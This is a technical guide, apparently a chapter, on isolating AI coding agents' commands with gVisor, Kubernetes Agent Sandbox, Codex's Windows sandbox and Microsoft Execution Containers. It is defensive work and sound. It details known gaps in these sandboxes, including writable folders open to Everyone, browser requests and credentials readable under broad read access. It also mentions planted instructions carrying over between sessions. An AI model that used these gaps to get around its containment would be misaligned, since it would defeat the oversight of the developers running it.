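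According to gVisor's security record, a running tally based on GKE's bulletins, the sandbox defended against 24 of 25 serious kernel flaws in 2026 and 105 of 109 since 2016. The project classes the rest as patched or open to mitigation. It chose and judged the cases itself, and Google had an interest in the outcome, but the total is high enough that a few generous judgements wouldn't change the overall result. The bigger limitation is that the tally covers Linux flaws, so it doesn't measure how many undiscovered flaws remain in the Sentry.

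In June, gVisor didn't help with a different kind of flaw, several of them in containerd, the program that prepares containers on each machine. According to Google Cloud's *GKE* bulletin feed, gVisor didn't stop attackers from compromising the host in two of the ways these flaws allowed, because containerd acted on an attacker's settings before it started gVisor. An attacker needed permission to create containers, so code confined to an existing sandbox couldn't use these flaws by itself. The risk is greater for a service that lets customers supply their own container images or settings.

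### What gVisor leaves exposed

gVisor faithfully carries out any operation that the configuration allows, so mounted files, reachable services and any credentials inside are as exposed as in an ordinary container.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare technology company where an audit of nine agents found 12 API keys in one agent's shell settings. gVisor would not have hidden those keys from the agent, so Maiti's design combines it with a separate container that holds the keys and adds them to approved requests, and with a list of permitted network destinations. The `invoices` policy divides the work in the same way, and gVisor would replace only the shared kernel there.

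Programs in gVisor run directly on the processor, so they can try side-channel attacks, which bypass system calls and infer another program's secrets from effects such as timing. The hardware and the host's kernel have to protect against these attacks. The Sentry doesn't prevent resource exhaustion either, so the host's control groups still have to limit memory and processor time.

Finally, the Sentry has to use the host's kernel for some things, including reading files, allocating memory and setting timers, so an attacker might still be able to exploit a flaw in the kernel code that handles them. The attacker would have less control over the requests than in an ordinary container, but some combination of ordinary operations might be enough to trigger the flaw.

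### Running the sample job

Docker can start a container with gVisor's `runsc` instead of its usual runtime, runC. Once `runsc` is installed, these commands register it with Docker and check that it works:

```bash
sudo runsc install
sudo systemctl restart docker
sudo docker run --rm --runtime=runsc --network none ubuntu dmesg
```

The last command prints the kernel's log. Under gVisor, this is a made-up log that begins with "Starting gVisor..." and continues with jokes, such as a line about committing a treasure map to memory. If the developer sees a permission error or her laptop's real log, the container isn't using gVisor.

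The hardened Docker script for the `invoices` tests needs only a few changes:

- The engine is now the ordinary one. The script used a rootless engine, but gVisor needs root rights to set up its network stack, and its Docker instructions use `sudo`. The start of the command becomes `sudo timeout -s KILL 10m docker run --runtime=runsc`, without `--context rootless`.
- `--user "$(id -u):$(id -g)"` replaces `--user 0:0`, so that the tests run under the developer's own user number.
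- An ordinary empty file should cover `.env` in place of `/dev/null`, because `/dev/null` is a device and gVisor supplies its own devices.
- The last line becomes `sudo docker kill invoices-run`.

She also has to rebuild the image with `sudo docker build`, since the two engines store their images separately. The build doesn't use gVisor, because `--runtime` applies only to `docker run`. That is acceptable here because `pip` installs only ready-built packages.

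Giving up the rootless engine makes a flaw in Docker's daemon more serious. But `runsc` drops its root privileges before any untrusted code starts, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry doesn't become root. Given how many kernel flaws appeared this year, gVisor on an ordinary engine seems the better choice for a package she doesn't know well.

The memory and processor limits work as before, but the host's kernel now applies the cap of 256 processes to gVisor's own processes and threads, not to those the tests start inside the Sentry. A test that keeps starting processes may therefore hit the memory limit first.

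The `runsc do` command is a quick way to try gVisor without Docker. By default, it gives the sandbox read-only access to the host's entire file system. It is useful for checking whether a program runs, but it should not be used for an agent's commands.

Perot and Chen also mention a new version of gVisor that can replace `bwrap`. In principle, the bubblewrap script could use it to gain a separate kernel without a container image. It would be important to check first that this version supports every option in the script, since an unsupported option could leave a path or a socket open.

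### Missing features and GPUs

The Sentry passes no system calls through to the host kernel, so a program can't use a Linux feature until gVisor's developers write their own version of it. They deliberately leave out many specialised features, such as unusual device controls. Programs that load kernel modules can't work.

gVisor's compatibility gaps have shrunk considerably. In September 2026, it gained support for systemd, so it can now run a nearly complete Linux system, including the GNOME desktop. In a demonstration on gVisor's blog, however, the sandbox reported itself as Linux 4.19, a version from 2018. Software that requires a newer version may fail to start, even if gVisor has the features it needs.

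The best evidence on everyday compatibility comes from Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. Its engineers compared gVisor with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times and found compatibility problems in about 1.7% of test cases. They say they fixed these problems, partly by having AI agents analyse the failures. Tencent's workloads were mostly code execution and software tests, like the `invoices` job, so the low figure is encouraging.

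Even a rare incompatibility can mislead an agent. If a test fails only because of gVisor, the agent may "fix" correct code. When a failure makes no sense, the developer should repeat the test in an ordinary container before accepting any changes, if she trusts the code enough to run it there.

Graphics processors (GPUs) need an exception to gVisor's main rule. Programs control an Nvidia GPU by sending requests to Nvidia's driver in the host's kernel, and the Sentry can't reimplement that driver. Instead, a gVisor component called nvproxy forwards the requests it recognises. Programs can therefore train or run a model inside gVisor, but an attacker may be able to reach a flaw in the driver. nvproxy also supports only particular driver versions, so updating the host's driver can stop GPU programs from working until gVisor supports the new version. A job that doesn't need a GPU, such as `invoices`,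 should not have access to one.

### Why some programs slow down

gVisor doesn't translate a program's instructions. A test that spends its time on arithmetic runs at nearly full speed, while one that opens thousands of small files pays for every detour through the Sentry.

Part of the delay comes from intercepting the call, because the processor has to stop the program, switch to the Sentry and switch back. If the Sentry then needs the host, it makes a system call of its own. Perot (2024), in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, explains that the host's kernel has to check each of these calls against the Sentry's filter, so the second layer of protection adds delay too.

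File access is a particular weakness of gVisor. A virtual machine's kernel may keep recently read data in its own memory, so it doesn't have to fetch it from the host again. The Sentry leaves more of this work to the host, which saves memory but can be slower. Installing a large set of JavaScript packages or searching a big Git repository is therefore likely to slow down more than the `invoices` tests. Maiti put the overhead for reading files in sequence at roughly 20 to 40 percent, but this hardly affected the agents' response times because they spent most of their time waiting for the model.

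Some of this slowness is avoidable in principle. Google and a few other companies make gVisor much faster with changes to the Linux kernel that other users don't have. Perot and Chen say that Linux's maintainers declined the changes because Google wholly owned gVisor, and they hope that the donation will remove that objection. Bradstock (2026), in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*, confirms that the foundation has accepted gVisor into its programme for early-stage projects, but the maintainers still have to approve the kernel changes. Until they do, a gVisor user on an ordinary laptop shouldn't expect the performance that Google gets.

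### Kubernetes and Agent Sandbox

An organisation that runs many agents usually needs Kubernetes to place their sandboxes on suitable machines. Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods. A setting called the runtime class determines which runtime starts each pod, so a cluster can use ordinary containers for trusted services and gVisor for generated code.

Agent Sandbox, a project by one of the Kubernetes developers' working groups, adds a type of object designed for agents. A normal Kubernetes service consists of interchangeable copies. A Sandbox object represents a single environment that keeps its identity and its data while an agent works in it. The example below follows Podala Narasimha's, shortened and adapted to the `invoices` image:

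```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: invoices-session
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      containers:
      - name: tests
        image: registry.example/invoices-tests@sha256:<digest>
        command: ["sleep", "infinity"]
        resources:
          limits: {cpu: "2", memory: 4Gi}
```

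`runtimeClassName` selects gVisor, which an administrator must already have set up on the cluster. `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the cluster's access token out of the sandbox. The `sleep` command keeps the container alive so the harness can run tests in it. A real configuration would also include the hardening options from the Docker script, written in Kubernetes syntax. The project is changing quickly, so the version on the first line may need updating.

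`runtimeClassName` is easy to leave out. If it's missing, Kubernetes starts the pod without reporting an error and uses the cluster's default runtime, which usually runs ordinary containers. An administrator can prevent this with a cluster-wide rule that rejects any pod in the agents' namespace that lacks the right runtime class.

Agent Sandbox relies on a separate runtime for isolation, such as gVisor or Kata Containers. Kata gives each pod a small virtual machine. Podala Narasimha regards both runtimes as mature, and recommends a new sandbox for each session, with no outside network access in most cases. If users shared a sandbox, instructions planted during one session could influence the next.

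Agent Sandbox can keep a pool of sandboxes ready for new sessions, which could otherwise wait a long time for one to be created. gVisor can save a running sandbox to disk, including its processes and memory, and restore it later on the same machine or another one. An agent could stop overnight and continue in the morning without occupying a machine in between. The saved files contain everything in the sandbox's memory, so they need the same protection as any secrets in it. *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE* (Kim and Moritz, 2026) reports starting up to 100,000 gVisor sandboxes in 17.3 seconds across thousands of machines.

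### On Windows

gVisor needs a Linux kernel underneath and runs only Linux programs. A Windows user has to run it inside a Linux virtual machine, such as the one that WSL2 provides. Systrap is usually the right platform there, since it doesn't need nested virtualisation.

When gVisor runs in a Linux virtual machine on Windows, the virtual machine already separates the code from the Windows kernel, and gVisor mainly protects the rest of the Linux machine, including other projects and credentials. A Windows folder that the user mounts into the sandbox is as exposed as any other mounted folder. gVisor doesn't help when an agent has to test a Windows program or run commands that depend on Windows. In those cases, the isolation has to come from Windows or from a Windows virtual machine.

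### Code execution in claude.ai

When a user of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, asks Claude to analyse a spreadsheet or draw a chart, Claude may write a program to do it. Anthropic runs the program on its own servers, in a gVisor container with a file system that lasts for one session. The program cannot access files on the user's computer.

Unlike a sandbox on a laptop, this one is mainly meant to keep one customer's code away from other customers and from Anthropic's own systems. Anyone with an account can ask Claude to run a program, so some of the code will be deliberately hostile, which makes a shared host kernel hard to justify.

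Before the launch, Anthropic focused most of its security work on the network configuration, the logins between internal services and the software that manages the containers. It reasoned that capable attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp for years, while nobody outside the company had tested the parts it had just built. Its proxy in Cowork later failed, which supported that choice.

To make a small change to `invoices`, the developer could upload the relevant files to claude.ai and download the results. A planted instruction would then expose only the files she uploaded, and her keys would stay on her laptop. But the workspace is temporary, and the agent couldn't work in her actual repository, so she would still need her own sandbox for regular programming.

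## Restricted tokens and separate accounts on Windows

Windows has no ready-made launcher like bubblewrap that can confine an arbitrary command line. To let Codex run commands directly on Windows, OpenAI's engineers had to build a sandbox from the system's ordinary permission checks. Those checks depend mostly on the identity a process runs under, so the sandbox has to run each command under an identity with fewer rights than the developer has.

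### Identities, permissions and tokens

Windows identifies every user, group and login session by a security identifier (SID), such as `S-1-5-32-544` for the local administrators group. A program can also invent a SID that belongs to no user or group, and Windows will accept it in permissions like any other. Wiesen calls these synthetic SIDs.

Each file and folder has an access control list (ACL). Each entry names a SID and allows or denies certain actions, such as reading, writing or deleting. New files normally inherit entries from their folder. Registry keys (where Windows keeps its settings), processes and many other objects have ACLs too.

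A process's access token contains the SID of its user, the SIDs of that user's groups, and privileges such as the right to load a driver. When `pytest` tries to open a file for writing, Windows compares the token's SIDs with the entries in the file's ACL. It checks the entries in order until one denies the request or, together, they have allowed all the requested access. Entries set directly on an object come before inherited ones, so a denial set on `.git` overrides the permission that `.git` inherits from the workspace.

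A new process normally receives a copy of its parent's token, so any limits in the token also apply to whatever `pytest` starts.

### Integrity levels and job objects

Windows also labels processes and objects with an integrity level, such as low, medium or high. Ordinary programs run at medium, and programs that the user starts as an administrator run at high. A process can't write to an object with a higher level than its own, even if the ACL allows it. By default it can still read higher-level files, so running a command at low integrity would not stop it from reading the developer's SSH keys.

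Windows can limit how much memory a program uses with job objects, which resemble Linux control groups. ACLs and integrity levels can't do this. A job object is a set of processes with shared limits, and new child processes join it automatically unless its settings let them leave. For the `invoices` policy, the harness could create a job with at most 256 processes and 4 GB of memory. It could also have Windows kill every process in the job when the time limit expires or the harness crashes. Creating a job doesn't require administrator rights. Jobs don't control which files or servers a command can reach.

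### What an ordinary account blocks

The simplest Windows sandbox is a second user account without administrator rights, which Windows calls a standard user.

| Resource | What a separate standard account blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Other users' profile folders, and changes to Windows or to programs installed for everyone | The account's own files, and any folder whose ACL admits all users |
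| System settings | Installing drivers and services, changing the firewall, managing other accounts | Settings that affect only this account |
| Processes | Stopping or inspecting other users' programs | Starting and controlling its own |
| Network | Almost nothing | The internet, the local network and services on the same computer |
| Memory, processor time and disk space | Nothing, unless an administrator sets limits | Whatever the computer has |

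The agent needs a separate account, because it would still have access to all the developer's files if it ran in her own standard account.

By default, any account that can log in can change the contents of a folder created directly on the `C:` drive, such as `C:\projects`. Giving the agent a separate account therefore does not protect repositories kept there.

An administrator could set up an account for the `invoices` tests with these PowerShell commands, assuming the developer's own account is `dev`:

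```powershell
$P = "C:\Users\dev\work\invoices"

New-LocalUser agent -Password (Read-Host "Password" -AsSecureString)
Add-LocalGroupMember -Group Users -Member agent
$sid = (Get-LocalUser agent).SID.Value

icacls $P /grant "agent:(OI)(CI)M"
icacls "$P\.git" /deny "agent:(OI)(CI)(DE,DC,WD,AD,WEA,WA)"
icacls "$P\.env" /deny "agent:F"

New-NetFirewallRule -DisplayName "Block agent" `
  -Direction Outbound -Action Block -LocalUser "D:(A;;CC;;;$sid)"
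```

The first `icacls` command lets the account change files in the workspace, and `(OI)(CI)` makes files and subfolders inherit that permission. The next two make `.git` read-only for the account and stop it from reading `.env`. The last command blocks the account's outbound connections. A complete version would also make the policy's other protected paths read-only. The developer could then start the tests with `runas /user:agent`. Windows disk quotas apply to individual accounts, so an administrator could also use one to enforce the policy's 5 GB limit on new files.

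The tests may well fail at first, because the usual Python installer for Windows puts Python in the developer's profile, where `agent` can't read it. She would have to install Python for all users or grant `agent` access to that folder. OpenAI had the same problem on a larger scale, since Codex has to work with whatever tools its users have installed.

### Why OpenAI rejected the built-in options

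OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains why Codex confines commands in the user's existing environment. Many developers have heavily customised laptop setups that take work to reproduce elsewhere, and some tools have to run on the host. Wiesen's team considered three Windows features with this in mind.

AppContainer gives a program access only to what its developer has listed in advance. That works when the developer knows what the program will need to access, but Codex runs shells, Git, package managers and any other program the agent chooses. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would run almost any software behind a stronger boundary, but it starts without the user's project or tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it.

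Integrity levels looked more promising. Without administrator rights, Codex could run commands at low integrity and label the workspace low, and Windows would then refuse writes almost everywhere else. But the label would also open the workspace to writes from every other low-integrity process on the computer. Some browsers and PDF readers use low integrity for the parts that handle untrusted content, so a compromised document viewer might be able to alter the developer's source code. An ACL entry for a single synthetic SID grants much narrower access.

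The objections to AppContainer and Windows Sandbox concern convenience and compatibility. If one of them fits a developer's job, OpenAI's decision not to use it is no reason to doubt its security.

### Two checks on every write

OpenAI based its design on the write-restricted token, which carries an extra list of SIDs. When a process with such a token tries to write, Windows makes two checks:

- In the account check, the process's user must have permission to write, as usual.
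- In the list check, at least one SID on the restricted list must have permission too.

Both must succeed. Reading requires only the account check.

Codex puts three SIDs on the list: the built-in group Everyone, the SID of the current login session, and a synthetic SID named `sandbox-write`. It then adds ACL entries for `sandbox-write` that allow writing and deleting in the workspace and any other folder the user has made writable, but deny writing in `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.

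In OpenAI's first design, commands still ran under the developer's own account. Writes from `pytest` would then have these results:

| Location | Account check | List check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source file in `invoices` | Passes: the developer can change her own code | Passes: `sandbox-write` has permission | Allowed |
| `invoices\.git` | Passes | Fails: an entry denies `sandbox-write` | Refused |
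| The developer's Documents folder | Passes | Fails: no SID on the list has permission | Refused |
| A folder that Everyone can change | Passes | Passes: Everyone is on the list | Allowed |

The last row shows a gap. Codex never granted access to that folder, but its existing ACL satisfies both checks. Removing Everyone from the list would close the gap but would probably break many programs, because Windows relies on that group to let them open shared objects such as the null device, which discards output sent to it. Codex instead warns users about folders that Everyone can write to. OpenAI's *Windows* advises removing that access where appropriate, then restarting Codex or repeating the sandbox setup.

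The default permissions on `C:\projects`, however, apply to a group called Authenticated Users, which isn't on Codex's list, so the list check refuses the write. Without the restricted token, a separate account could write there.

The token doesn't restrict reads. With a fully restricted token, Windows also checks reads against the list, but then every folder that Python or Git reads would have to grant access to a SID on the list.

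Permitted writes can still cause harm later, outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a code formatter, installed inside a project. A command could alter that copy, and the user's editor might run it the next time she saves a file. Git often ignores the folder that holds such packages, so the change might not appear when she reviews the agent's work.

### Why the firewall required separate accounts

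Without administrator rights, OpenAI's first design could only discourage network use, through its "advisory" environment variables and dummy scripts.

Administrator rights alone would not have solved the problem, because no kind of firewall rule matched the sandboxed commands and nothing else:

| What the rule matches | Why it doesn't work |
|---|---|
| The synthetic SID | Windows Firewall can't match a SID on a token's restricted list |
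| The program `codex.exe` | The rule doesn't cover Git, Python or other programs that Codex starts |
| The program `python.exe` | The rule also blocks Python when the developer runs it herself |
| The developer's account | The rule also blocks her browser and everything else she uses |
| A port or address | The rule applies to the whole computer and leaves other destinations open |

However, a Windows Firewall rule can target a specific user account. If sandboxed commands run under an account that nothing else uses, a rule for that account applies only to them. OpenAI gave up its goal of avoiding administrator rights so it could create such an account.

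An early Codex document, *Windows Sandbox Security Details*, records other weaknesses. The sandbox passed 37 of 41 tests. In three of the failures, it failed to block hidden data attached to a file, a write to a protected folder under a variant of its name, and a web page opened in the host's browser. In the fourth, the test of a dummy script stopped before showing whether the script had worked.

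These results are weak evidence about the current version, but the browser failure still shows a limit of restricted tokens. Windows Explorer opened the page on the command's behalf. A restricted token limits the process that holds it, but not a program outside the sandbox that accepts requests from that process. D-Bus creates the same problem on Linux.

### Setting up the accounts

OpenAI calls the final design the elevated sandbox, because its setup runs with administrator rights. The developer approves a prompt from User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks before giving a program those rights. A separate setup program then does the following:

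1. It creates the synthetic SID if none exists yet.
2. It creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`.
3. It encrypts the accounts' credentials with Windows' Data Protection API and stores them where neither account can read them.
4. It creates firewall rules that block all outbound network access for `CodexSandboxOffline`, or checks the rules if they already exist.
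5. It gives the accounts permission to read common folders, including the developer's profile, `C:\Windows`, `C:\Program Files` and `C:\ProgramData`.

Codex needs the stored credentials because Windows requires a login to start a program as another user. It must keep sandboxed commands from reading them, since an offline command with the online account's password could get around the firewall. OpenAI also tells users to leave out the `.sandbox-secrets` folder when they send in logs for support.

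Granting the read permissions can take a long time, so setup does it in the background. A command may therefore fail to read a folder shortly after installation and succeed later. The harness runs without administrator rights, so a flaw in its everyday operation doesn't directly give an attacker control of Windows.

### From the harness to the child process

When the agent runs the `invoices` tests, Codex starts `pytest` in stages:

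1. `codex.exe`, the harness, runs as the developer. The tests don't need the network, so it selects the offline account.
2. It starts `codex-command-runner.exe` as `CodexSandboxOffline`, using the Windows function `CreateProcessWithLogonW`. The runner doesn't have a restricted token yet.
3. The runner opens its own token and finds the SID of its login session.
4. It calls `CreateRestrictedToken` to make a write-restricted version with the same three kinds of SID on the list.
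5. It calls `CreateProcessAsUserW` to start `pytest` with that token.

The harness can log in to the sandbox account and create the restricted token itself, but it needs the runner to start the final process. When Wiesen's team tried to start that process directly from the harness, Windows blocked it. An ordinary program can start a process with a restricted version of its own token, but using another user's token requires a privilege that ordinary accounts don't have. The runner already runs under the sandbox account, so it doesn't need that privilege.

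The account check now applies to `CodexSandboxOffline`, which must have its own permission to write in the workspace. A write to the developer's Documents folder normally fails both checks, because neither the account nor any SID on the list has permission. A write to a folder where Everyone has write permission still passes both, so Codex's warning is still needed.

The two accounts give a command either full network access or none. The firewall rules don't cover `CodexSandboxOnline`, so a package installation under that account could contact any server. To limit `pip` to PyPI, the developer would also need an egress proxy and a way to block direct connections.

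Both Codex modes also use a private desktop by default. Programs on the same Windows desktop can interact with each other's windows, so a private desktop makes it harder for a command to interfere with the developer's open programs.

### Setup problems and slow permission changes

The elevated sandbox is hardest to install on company computers. Setup fails if the user can't approve the administrator prompt or if company policy forbids new local accounts or firewall rules. Setup can also appear to succeed, but commands then fail with Windows error 1385, which means the accounts exist but don't have permission for the type of logon the sandbox uses. An IT department can grant the missing logon right.

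ACLs are also slow to change. Windows stores inherited permissions with each file, so a new rule for a folder may mean updating every file below it, and a JavaScript project can contain tens of thousands of files. On macOS, Codex can generate a different policy file for Seatbelt, but on Windows even a small change in what the sandbox allows may require updating permissions across the workspace again.

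The permissions can also stop matching the policy later. OpenAI says a working sandbox may stop working for reasons that include moving a repository or changing the computer's permissions. If a command only lacks read access to one folder, the user can enter `/sandbox-add-read-dir` followed by the folder's full path to let commands read it for the rest of the session.

### Lasting changes to the file system

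ACL entries remain on the disk after the sandboxed processes exit, whereas a bubblewrap sandbox disappears with its last process. Wiesen considers the footprint of the first design fairly modest because its entries name a synthetic SID that nothing else uses. This reasoning applies less well to the final design, which also gives two real accounts permission to read the developer's files.

Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox* describes a GitHub discussion in which users complained about side effects. They reported that the sandbox accounts had read access to all of `C:\Users`, and in some cases to entire secondary drives. SSH stopped working for some of them because the Windows version of OpenSSH rejects private keys whose permissions are too broad. Users also found entries for the accounts after uninstalling Codex.

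These are individual reports and don't show how common the problems are. The SSH failure is credible because it follows directly from the permissions that Codex adds. A developer can run `icacls` on her private key before and after setup to see whether its entries changed. After uninstalling Codex, she can also check for leftover entries, which may appear as bare SIDs because the accounts no longer exist.

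### Broad read access

Normally, one Windows user can't read another user's profile, so a separate account would have hidden the developer's SSH keys. But Codex's setup grants that account read access to her profile, because OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to be able to read about as much as she can. OpenAI acknowledges that this may make files containing API keys readable.

A command run under the offline account can't upload a key directly, but the key can still reach the model provider in the command's output. If the agent then runs a command under the online account, it can send the key elsewhere more directly.

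Codex's permission profiles can deny access to chosen files. On Windows, the developer should test such a rule on a dummy file before relying on it because the default permissions are so broad. For `invoices`, the manual account described above comes closer to the policy because it starts without access to her profile. But it takes more work and would be a poor fit for someone who changes projects and tools every day.

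### The weaker fallback

OpenAI kept the first design as a fallback called `unelevated`. The user can choose either mode in Codex's `config.toml` file:

```toml
[windows]
sandbox = "elevated"   # or "unelevated"
```

OpenAI recommends `elevated` whenever it works. If setup can't finish, Codex may switch to the weaker mode, so a user who thinks the firewall is blocking commands should check which mode is active. The weaker mode still uses the restricted token to protect files from unwanted writes, but its network restrictions rely on settings that a program can ignore.

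According to Gadget Hacks, OpenAI suggested this mode to users who disliked the new accounts' broad read access. The mode avoids adding ACL entries that give those accounts access to the profile, but it does less for privacy because commands then run as the developer and can read whatever she can.

The fallback is tolerable for a short, supervised job with code the developer trusts, but it is a bad choice for an unattended agent on a computer that stores credentials. If company policy forbids the elevated mode, the developer can run Codex inside WSL2, where it uses the Linux sandbox.

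### Changes since the design was published

*Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026) dates Wiesen's account of the design to 13 May 2026. OpenAI's documentation describes the same two modes, but Codex has since gained a third option. In September, it began to accept `mxc` as a Windows sandbox setting, according to Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a list of one OpenAI developer's code changes. This setting selects Microsoft Execution Containers, a library that applies a written policy through the operating system's isolation features. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that the library is now generally available.

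The changes include a setting that makes Codex prefer MXC where it can, but this was off by default when OpenAI added it. OpenAI also calls `elevated` and `unelevated` "legacy" modes, which suggests it eventually wants to replace them. Anyone who relies on these modes still needs to check the accounts, firewall rules and disk permissions.

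## AppContainer and Microsoft Execution Containers

AppContainer gives a process a new identity that can access almost nothing, and someone has to grant whatever the process needs. The accounts in Codex's elevated sandbox, by contrast, start with broad read access to the developer's files. Microsoft originally built AppContainer for apps from the Windows app store. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) now use it to confine commands from AI agents.

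### An identity with almost no access

Windows derives a security identifier (SID) from each AppContainer's name. A process in the container still runs under the developer's account, but its access token also carries the container's SID.

Windows then makes two checks, much as it does with Codex's restricted token. Both the developer's account and the container must have access to a file. With the restricted token, Windows applies the second check only to writes, but with AppContainer it applies it to reads as well. If `pytest` tries to read the developer's SSH keys, her account passes the first check, but no entry in the keys' permissions gives the container access, so Windows denies the request.

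A capability is a SID that grants access to a class of resources. (Linux uses the same word for the separate pieces of an administrator's power.) A process in an AppContainer needs a network capability, such as `internetClient`, to connect to the internet. Leaving the capability out doesn't require administrator rights, whereas setting up Codex's firewall rules does. Windows Firewall can also match a container's SID, but not the synthetic SID on Codex's restricted list. A firewall rule can therefore cover one sandbox and every program inside it without affecting the developer's browser.

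An ordinary AppContainer belongs to the group ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES, which can read most of Windows and the programs in `C:\Program Files`. Few programs would start without that access. A stricter variant, the less-privileged AppContainer, belongs to a narrower group instead, so more software fails in it.

### Known applications and open-ended work

The developers of a photo viewer know that it needs access to the Pictures folder and perhaps the internet, so they can list both once and ship the list with the app. If the viewer later tries to access anything else, something has probably gone wrong.

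A coding agent has no such list, which is why Wiesen's team rejected AppContainer for Codex. OpenAI points out that compilers and build tools depend on files scattered outside the repository, so it is hard to write a list even for the expected tools.

The `invoices` tests are closer to the photo viewer, since they need only Python, two packages and one project. MXC tries to make harder cases manageable by letting the harness build a new list for each command. The preview included a function that read the developer's environment variables and returned the folders her tools needed, and another that did the same for temporary files. But Microsoft warned that some policies the preview generated were too permissive. This is hard to avoid with automatic lists, because a list that covers every tool is likely to include a folder that contains something private.

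### One policy file for the sample job

MXC is a library that a harness calls with a command and a policy. It applies the policy through whatever isolation features the operating system offers, runs the command and returns its output. Microsoft published the code as an early preview in June 2026, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) still described it as an early preview in July. MXC became generally available on 7 October, along with version 1.0 of the library for Rust, .NET and Node.js.

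The policy below is for the `invoices` tests. It assumes that the source code is in `src` and that Python is in its usual place in the developer's profile.

```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths": [
      "C:\\Users\\dev\\work\\invoices",
      "C:\\Users\\dev\\AppData\\Local\\Programs\\Python\\Python314"
    ],
    "readwritePaths": [
      "C:\\Users\\dev\\work\\invoices\\src",
      "C:\\Users\\dev\\work\\invoices\\tests",
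      "C:\\Users\\dev\\scratch\\invoices"
    ]
  },
  "network": { "egress": { "default": "deny" } },
  "timeoutMs": 600000
}
```

A short Node.js program reads the file, adds the command and runs it:

```typescript
import { readFileSync } from 'node:fs';
import { run } from '@microsoft/mxc-sdk/v1';

const policy = JSON.parse(
  readFileSync('C:/Users/dev/policies/invoices.json', 'utf8'));

const result = await run({
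  ...policy,
  command:
    'C:\\Users\\dev\\scratch\\invoices\\venv\\Scripts\\python.exe ' +
    '-m pytest -p no:cacheprovider C:\\Users\\dev\\work\\invoices\\tests',
});
console.log(result.stdout, result.stderr);
process.exitCode = result.exitCode;
```

The request follows the version 1.0 example in CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026). The name `readwritePaths` comes from Microsoft's preview documentation, so it may not match the current schema. The policy file is outside the workspace so that the agent's commands can't edit it.

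The policy makes the workspace readable and adds write access only for `src` and `tests`. This protects `.git` and the agents' settings, and it prevents the command from creating a missing `.mcp.json`. Making the whole workspace writable and listing `.git` as read-only, as the bubblewrap script does, would be simpler but may not work on Windows. Permissions for the same SID add up, so a read-only grant on `.git` doesn't cancel the write access that `.git` inherits from the workspace. The preview also didn't support denied paths on Windows.

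There are two small drawbacks. `pytest` can't save its cache at the top of the project, so the command turns the cache off. The `.env` file would also be readable, so the developer has to move it out of the workspace before the run.

### From the policy to a running process

Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, traced the preview's source code in June. Some details may have changed since then, but the code shows how a policy becomes a set of Windows restrictions. When MXC sets up the AppContainer itself, it works roughly like this:

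1. It registers an AppContainer under a name and obtains the SID. The same name gives the same SID on every run, so if a harness used one name for two projects, a permission left over from the first would also work in the second.
2. It adds the capabilities. Every container gets one called `AgenticAppContainer`. The `invoices` container doesn't get `internetClient`, because the policy denies network access.
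3. It applies the file rules, in one of the ways described below.
4. It prepares a fresh set of environment variables instead of copying those of the harness.
5. It creates the process in a paused state and attaches a job object.
6. It lets the process run.

The process is paused until the limits are in place, so the command never runs without them. The fresh environment excludes any access token stored only in the harness's own variables. It may still include variables the developer has saved permanently in her Windows settings, so she should print the variables once from inside the sandbox to check.

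By default, the job object stops the command from reading or changing the clipboard, sending keystrokes to other programs, switching desktops or logging the user off. Clipboard access matters because people often copy passwords from a password manager. MXC can also cut the process off from `win32k`, the part of the Windows kernel that handles windows and graphics. The tests don't need `win32k`, and blocking it leaves hostile code with less of the kernel to attack. Microsoft wrote a small test program that runs in the container and checks that the forbidden user-interface operations fail.

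Neither Holmwood's account of the policy nor CodeReport Global's example includes the limits on memory and the number of processes that `invoices` needs. The time limit is there, but the developer shouldn't assume that MXC will stop a test from using up all the memory.

Blocking all network access is simpler than allowing only PyPI. Holmwood found code that turned lists of permitted hosts into firewall rules for the container's SID, but Microsoft's preview documentation listed host filtering as not yet supported on Windows. The other method was a proxy, but programs on Windows could ignore it, as they can in Copilot's sandbox, which uses MXC. CodeReport Global advises developers to confirm the network rules on the system they use. For `invoices`, it is easier to install `tabulate` beforehand and give the agent's commands no network access.

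### Three ways to enforce the file rules

The preview could enforce file access in three ways, which Holmwood calls tiers. MXC chose the strongest one that the computer supported.

| Tier | How it enforces file access | What it leaves on the host |
|---|---|---|
| 1. BaseContainer | MXC hands the whole policy to Windows in one call, and Windows builds the container | No permission changes by MXC itself, since Windows manages the files' permissions |
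| 2. Brokered File System | A Windows component checks each request against a list of paths for that container | An entry in the component's list, which one command clears |
| 3. Host permissions | MXC adds entries for the container's SID to the permissions of the listed files and folders | Changed permissions until MXC removes them, and a record of each change |

Like Codex's use of permissions, the third tier is slow to apply to large folders and can leave permission entries behind after a run. MXC removes its entries when a run ends, including after many crashes or when the user presses Ctrl-C. If the computer loses power, the entries remain until MXC next starts and finds its records. To check for leftover entries, a developer can run `icacls` on the workspace and look for SIDs that begin with `S-1-15-2-`.

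The second tier avoids this work because it doesn't change the files' own permissions. But the standard build of the preview left it out, so a computer that couldn't use the first tier fell back to the third. Two computers could therefore enforce the same policy file in quite different ways.

The first tier is the most attractive because Windows can set up all the restrictions together. In June, the Windows function behind it still had "Experimental" in its name, though Microsoft had already documented it. Holmwood expected this tier to be the one that reached general availability. The October release requires fairly recent Windows updates, which is consistent with that expectation but doesn't confirm it.

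### The same policy on another system

In the preview, the shared policy format's results varied between operating systems more than Microsoft's description suggests. Microsoft presents the format as a way to use one set of rules on Windows, Linux and macOS.

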